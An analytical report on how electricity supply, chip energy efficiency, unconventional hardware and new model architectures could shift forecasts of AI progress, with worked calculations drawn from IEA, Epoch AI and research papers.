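Many developers are avoiding the grid by generating their own electricity, usually from gas. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online this way in 122 days. Doing the same at a much larger scale is harder. An isolated site can't draw on other plants when a turbine breaks, so it needs spares. The IEA estimates that such a site must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Private plants also need turbines from the same overstretched manufacturers as grid plants.

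Estimates of future private gas power vary widely. In *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) counted 47 GW of private gas projects for American data centres. Developers had begun clearing land or building at about a fifth of the projects, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW worldwide to be powering data centres by 2030. BloombergNEF counted 124 GW of announcements, but found target dates for only 56% of that capacity. It thinks the United States needs 48 GW by 2035 if the grid never connects more than 10 GW of new data centres a year, the most it has connected in any year so far.

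### Whether power will bind before 2030

Power is the binding constraint if companies have, or could easily buy, chips that they lack the electricity to run. Some analysts think it already is. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity limits American computing more than chips or data do. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* calls power the significant constraint on AI progress. In 2025 Anthropic warned of delays lasting years and blamed slow permits, though as an AI company it has an interest in faster ones.

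BloombergNEF provides the most specific version of the argument. It compared its capacity forecast with the capacity that expected sales of AI chips would require, and found a shortfall in the United States of 42 GW in 2030 and 63 GW in 2033, which it attributes to energy constraints. However, the chip forecast is an upper limit because it assumes no other constraints. Some of the chips may go abroad, replace older ones or go unsold.

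Epoch AI has argued since December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, mainly because electricity is cheap compared with the hardware that uses it. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers. If the equipment lasts five years, the midpoint of $45,000 comes to $9,000 a year. One kilowatt running all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $1,300 at 15 cents each. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only about 13%, while leaving the hardware idle for a year would waste $9,000 per kilowatt. A company whose hardware would otherwise sit idle can therefore afford very expensive power. By the IEA's figures, even a nuclear plant costs only a tenth to a fifth as much per kilowatt as the data centre it would supply.

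AI companies can get power despite the five-year queue for turbines by outbidding other customers, using other equipment such as solar panels with batteries, and making better use of existing power plants. If they all offer more for the same turbines, the price rises but the number of turbines stays the same until the factories expand. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to data centers.

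Grids need their full capacity for only a few hours a year. Ostrovsky reports that data centres could free up 76 GW for themselves by cutting their annual consumption by 0.25% at peak times. They would lose the equivalent of about 22 hours of full operation a year, which is trivial. Ostrovsky adds that companies would already be doing this if it were easy, and shutting down part of a training run at short notice is technically difficult.

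So far the evidence favours Epoch AI's view. It found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and memory was scarcer than electricity. But its case is stronger for 2027 than for 2030, because companies have used the easiest sites and the spare turbines first, and data centres are becoming large enough to strain the grid as a whole. Power shortages seem likely to delay many projects and make computing more expensive through 2028, and there is a substantial chance that they will limit total growth by the end of the decade.

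### How far a slowdown would push back the dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out what slower growth in computing would do to time horizons. Their model has two parts. First, a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute:

growth of time horizon = k × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

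Growth rates here are logarithmic, so growing fourfold a year counts as twice as fast as growing twofold. The estimate of k is about 0.45. In the second part, better algorithms come only from experiments, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiments each receive a constant share of the company's computing, halving the growth rate of that computing also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

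They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, which implied that its computing would grow at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The projected date for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the projected date was seven years later than on the old trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. If growth halves two years from now, a milestone that was three years away will have one year's progress left. That progress will take two years, so the milestone will arrive a year late. A milestone that was seven years away will have five years' progress left, which will take ten years, so it will arrive five years late.

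These dates are outdated because the forecast assumed that horizons double every seven months, and they have since grown faster. The relationship between computing and progress is more useful, but it depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms improve only through experiment compute. The table shows what happens under other assumptions when the growth of computing falls from 4x to 2x a year. The first two results are from the paper, and the others follow from its estimates.

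| What drives algorithmic progress | Fall in the growth rate of time horizons |
|---|---|
| Experiment compute alone | 50% |
| Experiment compute and human staff, with staff growing 1.6 times a year | about 45% |
| Neither: algorithms improve 3.5 times a year regardless | about 26% |
| Experiment compute and research labour, with AI raising the growth of labour to almost 7 times a year | 0% |

Adding human researchers makes little difference, because companies can't hire fast enough to compensate. AI researchers could make a very large difference, and in the last row they make up for all the missing compute. That is probably too optimistic, because AI workers need chips too, and the calculation assumes that thinking can replace experiments to a considerable extent. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its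 own algorithms without additional hardware. Their forecast is therefore least informative about the scenarios with the shortest timelines.

They also tested the first part of the model. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers used their compute. This supports the link between compute and ability, but it provides no evidence about where algorithms come from. The gains levelled off slightly in the largest models. Allowing for this increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

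The same calculation applies to a power shortage. Suppose electricity use at AI sites triples between 2025 and 2030, as the IEA expects, and chips keep getting about 40% more efficient each year. Computing would then grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of 2.5, or at 60% of the present logarithmic rate. Suppose also that time horizons now double every four months and that the slowdown begins a year from now.

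| Distance to the milestone | No slowdown | Algorithms slow down with compute | Algorithms unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 doublings | 28 months | 38 months | 31 months |
| 14 doublings | 56 months | 85 months | 65 months |

A power shortage would hardly change the early end of a forecast, such as a 10% chance of automated coding by January 2027, because that depends on chips that companies have already installed. But it could add years to the median of someone who expects the milestone in the 2030s.

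Even the table may overstate the delay for the leading companies, which can take a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year in November 2026, while the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. Spending can't outpace capacity like this indefinitely, but it could protect the leading companies from the delay for a year or two.

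### Signs that power has become the limit

Chips sitting unused in warehouses would be much stronger evidence of a power shortage than slower growth in computing, which could also happen because investors lost patience or memory ran out. Estimates of AI's power use can fail to reveal these idle chips. Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW at the end of 2025, for example, is calculated by multiplying chip sales by the power each chip needs, so it includes chips that nobody has plugged in. A forecaster therefore needs a separate count of working sites. Epoch AI makes one from satellite images and permits, and by September 2026 it covered 44% of the world's AI computing, according to its *AI data centers*.

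Memory chip inventories are an indirect indicator of whether power is limiting AI computing. They fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' in late 2025, which suggests that companies could still find somewhere to use every chip they could get. If power became the limit, inventories should rise and prices should fall while AI companies were still trying to expand. Inventories might not stay high for long, because buyers with nowhere to put their chips would soon cut their orders.

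The opening dates of the largest sites are easier to follow. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Google's Goodnight site as reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids as reaching 3.5 million in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion as reaching 3.7 million in January 2028. The record for a single site had been doubling every seven months. At that rate it would reach about 5 million by then, so growth at the largest sites will slow somewhat even if all three open on time.

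A single late data center opening would be weak evidence of a power shortage. If a project has an 80% chance of being late when power is short and a 55% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.5. The reason for the delay is more informative. Several finished buildings full of chips and waiting for electricity would justify moving the later part of a timeline back by a year or more. Unfinished buildings could equally reflect a shortage of electricians or money.

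Turbine lead times give the earliest warning, but they are ambiguous, since a longer queue can mean that manufacturers are delivering record numbers and customers want even more. A rise in the wait from five years to seven would affect the supply of power after 2031 but barely change forecasts for 2028. Comparing the queue with the amount of new data-centre capacity that receives power each year would help. If the American grid connected 15 or 20 GW in 2027, well above its record of 10 GW, power would be a weak reason to expect late dates, however long the queue for turbines.

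## Getting more computation from the same energy

A company that can't get more electricity can still do more computing if its chips perform more operations with each joule. Computing decouples from energy when operations per joule grow as fast as the demand for computing, so that power use stays flat. If efficiency grows more slowly, power has to make up the difference:

growth of power = growth of compute ÷ growth of operations per joule

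If training compute grows fourfold a year and energy efficiency grows 1.4-fold, power must grow about 2.9-fold a year (4 / 1.4). The compute figure now looks low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The efficiency figure, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), hasn't changed, so the newer compute figure implies that power must grow about 3.6-fold a year.

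The power used by the largest training runs has grown more slowly than that, at a little over twofold a year, mainly because the runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that their duration has grown about 1.4 times a year, which reduces the required growth in power to 3.6 / 1.4, or about 2.6 times a year. Runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, and on current trends frontier models will reach that length around 2027. After that, companies will have to increase power 3.6 times a year to keep training compute on trend, or let its growth slow.

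Growth is slower across the whole industry. The computing power of newly sold chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, so the electric power they need grows by a factor of about 1.8. At the largest single sites, computing power doubles every seven months and, according to Epoch AI, electric power capacity doubles every ten. These rates equal annual growth factors of 3.3 and 2.3, so computing power per watt again grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

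So computation has grown faster than the energy it uses, but energy use has grown too. A more efficient chip can still shorten AI timelines while total electricity use keeps rising.

### Where the savings come from

New generations of chips provide the steadiest gains, but the size of those gains depends heavily on who measures them and how. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 46 generative AI models on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200. For each chip, they used the setup that consumed the least energy while responding within the same time limit. For language models, the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. That is about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule, somewhat short of the doubling that 40% a year would give over the roughly two years between the chips. Results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The median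 saving was 15% for image generation and 4% for video.

The efficiency advantage of Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, depends heavily on the baseline. Nvidia's chart showed it producing ten times as much output per megawatt as the GB200. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, pointed out that the GB200 in that chart was running 2025 software. Against the newer GB300 with software from July 2026, Rubin's lead was about 2x when each user received up to 100 tokens a second, and about 4x at 200. At 300 it reached 5.4x, mostly because the GB300 could barely run at that speed. These results came from a pre-production machine running one fairly old model.

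NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* later reported a gain of up to 30-fold over the GB300 on recorded coding sessions, and of up to 15-fold for the GB300 over the H100's generation. Multiplying the two would give a 450-fold gain in about four years, but that is not a credible measure of operations per joule, because each "up to" figure comes from the conditions least suited to the older machine.

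Lower numerical precision has also been a large source of efficiency gains. Chips once did most AI arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, and have moved to 8 and then 4 bits. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplication should ideally need a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Real savings are much smaller. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit versions of models used a median of 30% more energy than 16-bit versions when the chip handled 8 to 16 requests at once, because converting numbers took extra work. With 65 to 256 requests, the 8-bit versions used 11% less.

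Efficiency gains from lower precision are also running out. Rubin can store a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at 3.125 bits each. According to Ibarra and colleagues, that would shrink Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090. But precision can't go much below three bits, so anyone extrapolating efficiency should check that the figures don't include a one-time change of precision.

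Moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical values of about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for a 16-bit operation and about 5,000 for reading one bit from external memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as using it. Using each number many times once it has been fetched saves energy. A chip that answers many requests together reads the model's weights once for the whole batch. In the Michigan measurements by Chung and colleagues, larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5, though each user waited a little longer. More memory can also help by making room for larger batches. One chip running the model GPT-OSS 120B had room for only 64 requests at a time, while two chips could take 2,048 and used less energy in total.

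Improvements in cooling can add less computation. Operators measure cooling efficiency by power usage effectiveness, the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers, and Data Center Dynamics describes them competing to get below 1.1. At 1.1, removing all remaining overhead would save 9% of the site's power. AI sites must have somewhat more to gain, since Ostrovsky reports that less than half of their power goes to the AI chips and that cooling takes a significant share of the rest. Rubin can run on coolant at 45°C, which a purpose-built site can supply without chillers. Still, if cooling took a fifth of a site's power, eliminating that use would allow only a one-time 25% increase in computing.

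### Cheaper requests and higher consumption

The largest savings come from running trained models, where better chips combine with better software and smaller models. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, faster than any energy technology has ever improved. Google reported that its energy use per query fell 33-fold in one year and put its median text request at 0.24 watt-hours (*Google says it dropped the energy cost of AI queries by 33x*). Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimated a similar 0.31 watt-hours in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* and thought a further 8- to 20-fold reduction was possible.

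They also found that some prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed conditions unlike those in a working data centre. Comparing one of these older estimates with a new company figure will therefore overstate how much energy use has fallen.

Operations per joule rise by only 40% a year, so they can't account for most of a tenfold yearly fall in the energy needed for a task. The rest comes from needing fewer operations, for example by using models that activate only some of their weights for each token. A Qwen 3 model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time needed 3.6 times less energy per token than a 32-billion-weight model that uses all of them. *Intelligence Per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) proposes dividing a model's accuracy by the power it draws, which combines both kinds of progress in one measure. Forecasters need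 to separate the two, because effective compute already includes better algorithms, and including them in energy efficiency as well would count them twice.

Electricity use at AI sites still rose by half in 2025, while the number of users tripled. If the energy per task did fall tenfold, that was enough electricity for about 15 times as many tasks like the previous year's, or five times as many per user. People and companies used the savings for requests that need more energy. The IEA says that agents, reasoning and video can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. In a presentation for the agency, Kauf showed text requests using tenths of a watt-hour and agentic requests using tens of watt-hours.

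Chung and colleagues measured part of this difference directly. Solving a problem with step-by-step reasoning took 4,625 joules on average, against 184 for an ordinary chat reply. The reasoning answers were ten times as long, and each token also took more energy because long texts fill the chip's memory, so it can process fewer requests at once. Generating a short video took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules. Oviedo and colleagues calculated that if a tenth of all requests involved long reasoning, overall energy use would more than double.

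*Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that this will continue, and compares cheap tokens to James Watt's steam engine, which increased demand for coal by making it more useful. It claims that every tenfold fall in price expands the market more than tenfold. That fits the recent record, but AI also became much more capable as it got cheaper, so we can't tell from the record how much of the growth was due to price.

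For AI timelines, this rebound is mostly a sign of demand, though it can slow research if customers and experiments compete for the same chips. Epoch AI thinks that if current trends continue, a shortage of computing is likely soon for the long documents and sessions that agents need. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times, so each unit of computing could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

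### How far ordinary chips can still improve

The Landauer bound limits how little energy ordinary computing can use. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Photons = Tokens* puts today's logic gates at a thousand to a million times this bound. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, by DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, puts computers at 100 to 10,000 times a very similar limit. Some of that gap can't be closed, because a bit stored with so little energy would flip at random. Storing it reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times more energy.

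A practical limit has to include the wires as well. Ho and colleagues estimated one for CMOS, the transistor technology in practically all digital chips, with the formula

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range, drew thousands of random combinations, and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Dividing by 16 gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. They summarize the wide uncertainty as room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement.

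Much of that room for improvement depends on voltage. Chips run at about 0.7 volts, and lowering this to 0.25, near the middle of the assumed range, would cut the energy lost in wires by a factor of eight. But the industry's own roadmap projects 0.6 volts, which would save only about a quarter. Other engineers are much more pessimistic. A 2023 talk from Sandia National Laboratories estimated that individual conventional CMOS devices were only about a factor of ten from their ultimate limits, though the talk was meant to argue for a different kind of chip. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also written in favour of alternatives, describes progress as flattening near a floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues for this, although their central estimate for a 16-bit operation is about 3.4 femtojoules.

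If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, it would reach a limit of ten times its 2023 level in about 2030, and a limit of 200 times the level of the H100, released in 2022, in about 2038. The disagreement over the limit therefore matters a good deal for someone who expects automated AI research in the 2030s, but very little if they expect it in 2028. Gains in chip design and software could continue after the devices stopped improving.

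### Hardware that works differently

Ho and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to analogue, optical, in-memory or reversible designs. Any sudden jump in efficiency would probably have to come from one of these or from something equally unfamiliar. All of them work in some form, but it is hard to make them run a large model, including the memory and wiring it needs, on less energy than digital chips, which will have improved in the meantime.

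Analogue in-memory computing has some of the best evidence behind it. The chip stores each weight as an electrical property of a memory cell, applies voltages that represent the inputs, and adds the resulting currents to get the answer. This avoids moving the weights and needs far fewer parts. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) discusses a cell made of two transistors and a capacitor, whereas Ho and colleagues count about 300 transistors in a digital 4-bit multiplier. But the same study attributes up to half of a modern chip's energy use to the connections between devices. If those connections use half the energy, eliminating all the energy used for arithmetic would only double efficiency.

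IBM built an analogue chip in 2023 that reached 12.4 trillion operations per joule on speech recognition, several times more than an H100 achieves at 8 bits. But the largest network in its tests had about 45 million weights, and Kimi K3 has about 60,000 times as many. Training is harder still, because it changes the weights constantly, and analogue memory is imprecise and slow to rewrite.

Optical processors multiply numbers by passing light through adjustable components. In 2025 the company Lightmatter ran standard image and language networks on one, with nearly the accuracy of digital hardware. The processor performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion per joule, less than the H100's 1.4 trillion, because converting signals between light and electronics also takes energy. Optical links that carry data between ordinary chips seem likely to become practical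 sooner than optical arithmetic.

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons that send brief pulses and are otherwise inactive, so they save the most energy when few neurons are firing. Large language models keep most of the circuits they use busy, which removes much of this advantage. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 research system, had 1.15 billion artificial neurons, and Intel reported over 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on conventional neural networks. That figure doesn't come from training or running a frontier model.

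Reversible computing could in theory go below the Landauer bound, because it avoids erasing information and recovers the energy stored in each transistor instead of turning it into heat. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) simulates such logic and cites a physical 8-bit superconducting adder that lost only 24 kT per junction. An adder is a very small part of a processor, and superconductors need refrigeration to a few degrees above absolute zero. Reversible circuits made from ordinary transistors save energy by switching slowly, so the same amount of computing needs more chips, and chips already cost much more than the electricity they use.

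Thermodynamic computing is the least developed approach. It uses the random fluctuations in a circuit to draw samples from a probability distribution, as some image generators must. In 2025 the company Extropic estimated that this could take about one ten-thousandth of the energy a conventional chip uses. The estimate came from simulating a system that generated tiny pictures of clothes.

### Computing where the power is

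Companies can also get round a local power shortage by splitting a training run across sites, though this leaves operations per joule about the same. Each site trains on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange their updates to the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were both trained across several clusters of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Epoch AI expects the largest run of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, and has sketched a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, each needing about 830 megawatts. It thinks companies will build multi-gigawatt sites first.

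Data centres in orbit would avoid the grid and local opposition, and in the right orbit they would have sunlight almost all the time. The chips would still need as much energy as on Earth. Supplying one gigawatt would take about 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency, plus more than a square kilometre of radiators, since heat can leave only as radiation in a vacuum. In November 2025, Google announced plans for two test satellites by early 2027, and the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100. The largest data centre on the ground has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Orbital computing could matter in the 2030s if launches become much cheaper, but a successful test satellite should hardly affect a forecast for this decade.

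### Results that should change a forecast

The effect of an efficiency gain depends on whether power is the binding constraint. The table assumes that power becomes the constraint a year from now and that electricity for AI then grows about 25% a year, as the IEA's forecast implies. As in the earlier calculation for a power shortage, time horizons double every four months before the slowdown, and algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

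| Yearly gain in operations per joule | Yearly growth of compute | Time to a milestone 7 doublings away | 14 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.5x | 48 months | 112 months |
| 1.4x (current trend) | 1.7x | 38 months | 85 months |
| 2x | 2.5x | 28 months | 56 months |

If efficiency doubled every year instead of every two years (about 40% a year), that would cancel the whole delay. A slowdown to 20% a year would add more than two years to the distant milestone. If two successive chip generations both improved faster than 40% a year, or both improved more slowly, at the same numerical precision, that would be good evidence of a speedup or a slowdown.

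If chips or memory are the constraint, these differences mostly disappear, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. When memory is as scarce as it was in 2026, a design that needs less memory might increase the supply of computing more than one that needs less power.

A laboratory demonstration should change a forecast very little, because impressive ones appear whether or not a usable product is coming. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance that unconventional hardware will make AI training five times as efficient before 2030. The probability that someone will announce a 100-fold gain on a small task next year is perhaps 95% if that improvement is coming and 80% if it isn't. The announcement should raise the forecast from 3% to about 3.5%.

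A fivefold gain would be much stronger evidence if an outside laboratory measured it while training a large model, included memory, conversion and cooling, and used hardware already in volume production. If such a result had a 60% chance of appearing in the first case and 2% in the second, it would raise the 3% probability to nearly 50%. By then, the gain would also be close to affecting the world's computing capacity. That capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, so chips less than a year old make up about 60% of it, and a better chip can spread quickly once factories are making it in large numbers.

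## What a new architecture would have to do to change the dates

A better architecture would give a company more capable AI from the same amount of computing, whereas better chips give it more computing from the same amount of electricity. A new architecture needs no new factories, so a company could adopt one in its next training run. How far that would move AI timelines depends on what the new design improves, and the transformer's weaknesses suggest what it could improve.

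### How a transformer works

A transformer splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens to each vector, and then a small network processes each vector separately.

For the attention step, the layer computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for the kind of information relevant to this token, the key for the kind of information the token holds, and the value for the information itself. The layer multiplies a token's query by the key of every token so far to get relevance scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

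attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%.

After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates how loss is measured with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 25% after seeing the first three words, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Companies then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

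Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. This quadratic growth matters mainly for very long texts, because the rest of the work grows only in proportion to length. In a standard transformer with vectors of 8,192 numbers, the comparisons account for about 9% of the arithmetic for a text of 10,000 tokens and about 91% for a text of a million. A design that eliminated them would cut the arithmetic by a factor of 11 for the long text but only 1.1 for the short one.

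Memory is often the tighter limit. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, the system stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with every token. A model with 80 layers that stores 1,024 numbers for each key and each value, at two bytes a number, needs about a third of a megabyte per token. A single user with 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 33 gigabytes, a large part of one chip's memory.

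Finally, the weights stay fixed after training. Anything a model works out during a session is stored only in the text and the cache, so the next session starts without it. Developers work around this by having models write notes for later sessions, or by training a new version on records of past work.

### The value of a constant multiplier

The simplest improvement cuts the compute needed for a given ability by the same factor m at every scale. Suppose effective compute is E₀ today and grows g-fold a year, and a milestone needs E₁. The milestone arrives after t years, where E₀ × gᵗ = E₁, so

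t = ln(E₁ / E₀) / ln g

The new architecture raises the starting point from E₀ to m × E₀. Subtracting the new waiting time from the old one gives

time saved = ln m / ln g

The formula no longer includes the distance to the milestone, so a constant multiplier saves as much time on a milestone ten years away as on one three years away.

| Compute multiplier | Time saved if g = 24 | Time saved if g = 6 |
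|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3 months | 5 months |
| 10x | 9 months | 15 months |
| 100x | 17 months | 31 months |

A g of 24 combines fourfold yearly growth in training compute with a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms. If training compute stopped growing, g would be 6, and the multiplier would save more time because companies would otherwise have needed longer to make up the same factor.

These figures assume that switching architectures causes no setback, but companies have spent years adapting their training methods, software and chips to transformers. If switching set back a company's ordinary algorithmic work by six months, it would lose a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of 6). A tenfold multiplier would shrink to about fourfold, and the saving at g = 24 would fall from nine months to five.

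The formula also assumes g stays the same. A design that cut the compute needed for each experiment tenfold would let researchers run more experiments, and algorithms might improve faster. In the model Whitfill and colleagues used to study a compute slowdown, the speedup would be temporary, because long-run progress depends on how fast experiment compute grows.

### An advantage that grows with scale

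Some improvements are worth more to larger models. Loss falls with training compute C roughly according to a scaling law:

loss = irreducible loss + a × C^(−α)

The irreducible loss is what remains even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest shrinks. Suppose the present design has an exponent of 0.09, a new one has 0.10, and the two perform equally well when trained with 10²⁰ FLOP. The new design's multiplier at any other scale is

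m = (C / 10²⁰)^(0.10/0.09 − 1)

| Training compute of the new design | Multiplier over the old design |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 0.46x |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1x |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.2x |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6x |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 10x |

In a small test at 10¹⁷ FLOP, the better design would look less than half as efficient as the old one, so a researcher could easily abandon it.

If a company switched at 10²⁶ FLOP and kept increasing its compute fourfold a year, the multiplier would start at 4.6 and grow by 17% a year. If g were otherwise 24, a milestone four years away would arrive eight months earlier, and one ten years away would arrive eleven months earlier. With a constant multiplier of 4.6, either would arrive just under six months earlier.

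### Abilities that more compute would not have bought

The formula for time saved fails when the old architecture could not have gained the new ability with any amount of compute. The usual example is lasting learning from experience, for which today's models rely entirely on notes they keep.

A breakthrough in lasting learning should move a forecast more if the forecaster already thought it was likely to be necessary. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that a milestone needs only better versions of today's models, and in that case a 50% chance that it arrives by the end of 2029. In the other 40%, the milestone also needs lasting learning, and the chance by that date is only 10%. The overall forecast is 34%. If a company then demonstrated lasting learning convincingly, the 10% might rise to 50%, which would raise the overall forecast to 50% too. Someone who started with the same chances in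 each case, but thought lasting learning was only 10% likely to be necessary, would move from 46% to 50%.

The programming agents of December 2025 are evidence for the second forecaster's view, because they became useful without any such technique. They are weaker evidence about jobs that depend on knowledge of particular colleagues or equipment built up over months.

### How much past progress came from architecture

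*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier range of two- to sixfold. With a twofold improvement, g would be 8, and a tenfold multiplier would save 13 months. These estimates cover better data and training methods as well as architecture. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep utilization steady as chips get faster and clusters larger. The estimates miss this work because outsiders would record it as growth in compute.

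*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify which changes had produced the gains in algorithmic efficiency, which an earlier study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI had put at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer itself, they had reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7.

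They found the missing gains when they varied the scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. To reach the weakest performance level they compared, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to 2017 compute budgets, the gap was about 77-fold.

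For 2023 budgets, they could account for a total gain of 3,360x:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7x |
| Improvements worth the same at every scale | 2.6x |

On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of that total, more than all the other identified changes combined. But the evidence comes from models with at most 29 million weights, and the large multipliers depend on extrapolating the fitted curves by several orders of magnitude. A slightly different exponent for the LSTM would change those multipliers a lot, and LSTMs might have scaled better if anyone had tuned them as thoroughly as transformers.

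These results allow a rough estimate of what a second change of that size would do. With the transformer exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to go from the 7.9-fold gap to the 29-fold gap, so the lead grows about 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a successor appeared today with a 77-fold lead over the transformer, and that lead grew at the same rate. With g otherwise at 24, a milestone four years away would come 21 months sooner, and one ten years away would come 32 months sooner. Even after this very large revision, someone who had expected automated AI research in the late 2030s would still not expect it this decade.

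Since 2019, architecture seems to have contributed much less. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training data from each year. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes only 3.7-fold, or about 24% a year. This is consistent with the LSTM result, because the recipes start after the transformer had taken over. But the test would miss improvements that help only large models or that companies kept secret, and its scores came from ten fairly easy benchmarks.

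If many gains depend on scale, part of the sixfold yearly improvement comes from growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of ever-larger modern transformers improves 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but 0% a year when compared with slightly simpler transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold. They conclude that a limit on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. This would add to the delay from having fewer experiments.

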